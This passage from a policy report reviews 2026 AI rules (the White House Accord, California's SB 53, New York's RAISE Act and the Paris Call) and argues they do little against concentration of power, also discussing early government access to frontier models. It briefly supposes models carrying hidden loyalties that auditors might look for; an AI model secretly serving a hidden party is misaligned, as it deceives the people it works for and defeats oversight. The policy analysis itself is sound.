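Governments and companies adopted several sets of rules in 2026, but few deal with concentration. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) describe the White House Accord. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* covers the two state laws, and The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* covers the international declaration.

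| Measure | Binding? | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
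| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

These rules cover safety practice and disclosure. They don't limit how far ahead a developer may get, require it to share an internal model, or settle whose orders a model should follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

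Some provisions could still help indirectly. SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which is the closest any of the four comes to spreading capability. Its whistleblower protections might encourage an employee to report a plot, though the law mainly addresses physical harm, cyberattacks and loss of control. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it should not keep small competitors out. Auditors under the White House Accord could look for hidden loyalties if the minimum standards due by the end of January 2027 require it.

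Another federal policy could make concentration worse. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers offer their most capable models to the US government up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Early access lets officials test for dangers, but it also gives the executive branch a period when few others can use the same models. In September a group of advocates objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority and asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Publishing it would not end the government's early access, but Congress and the courts could see what the executive branch had agreed with the companies.
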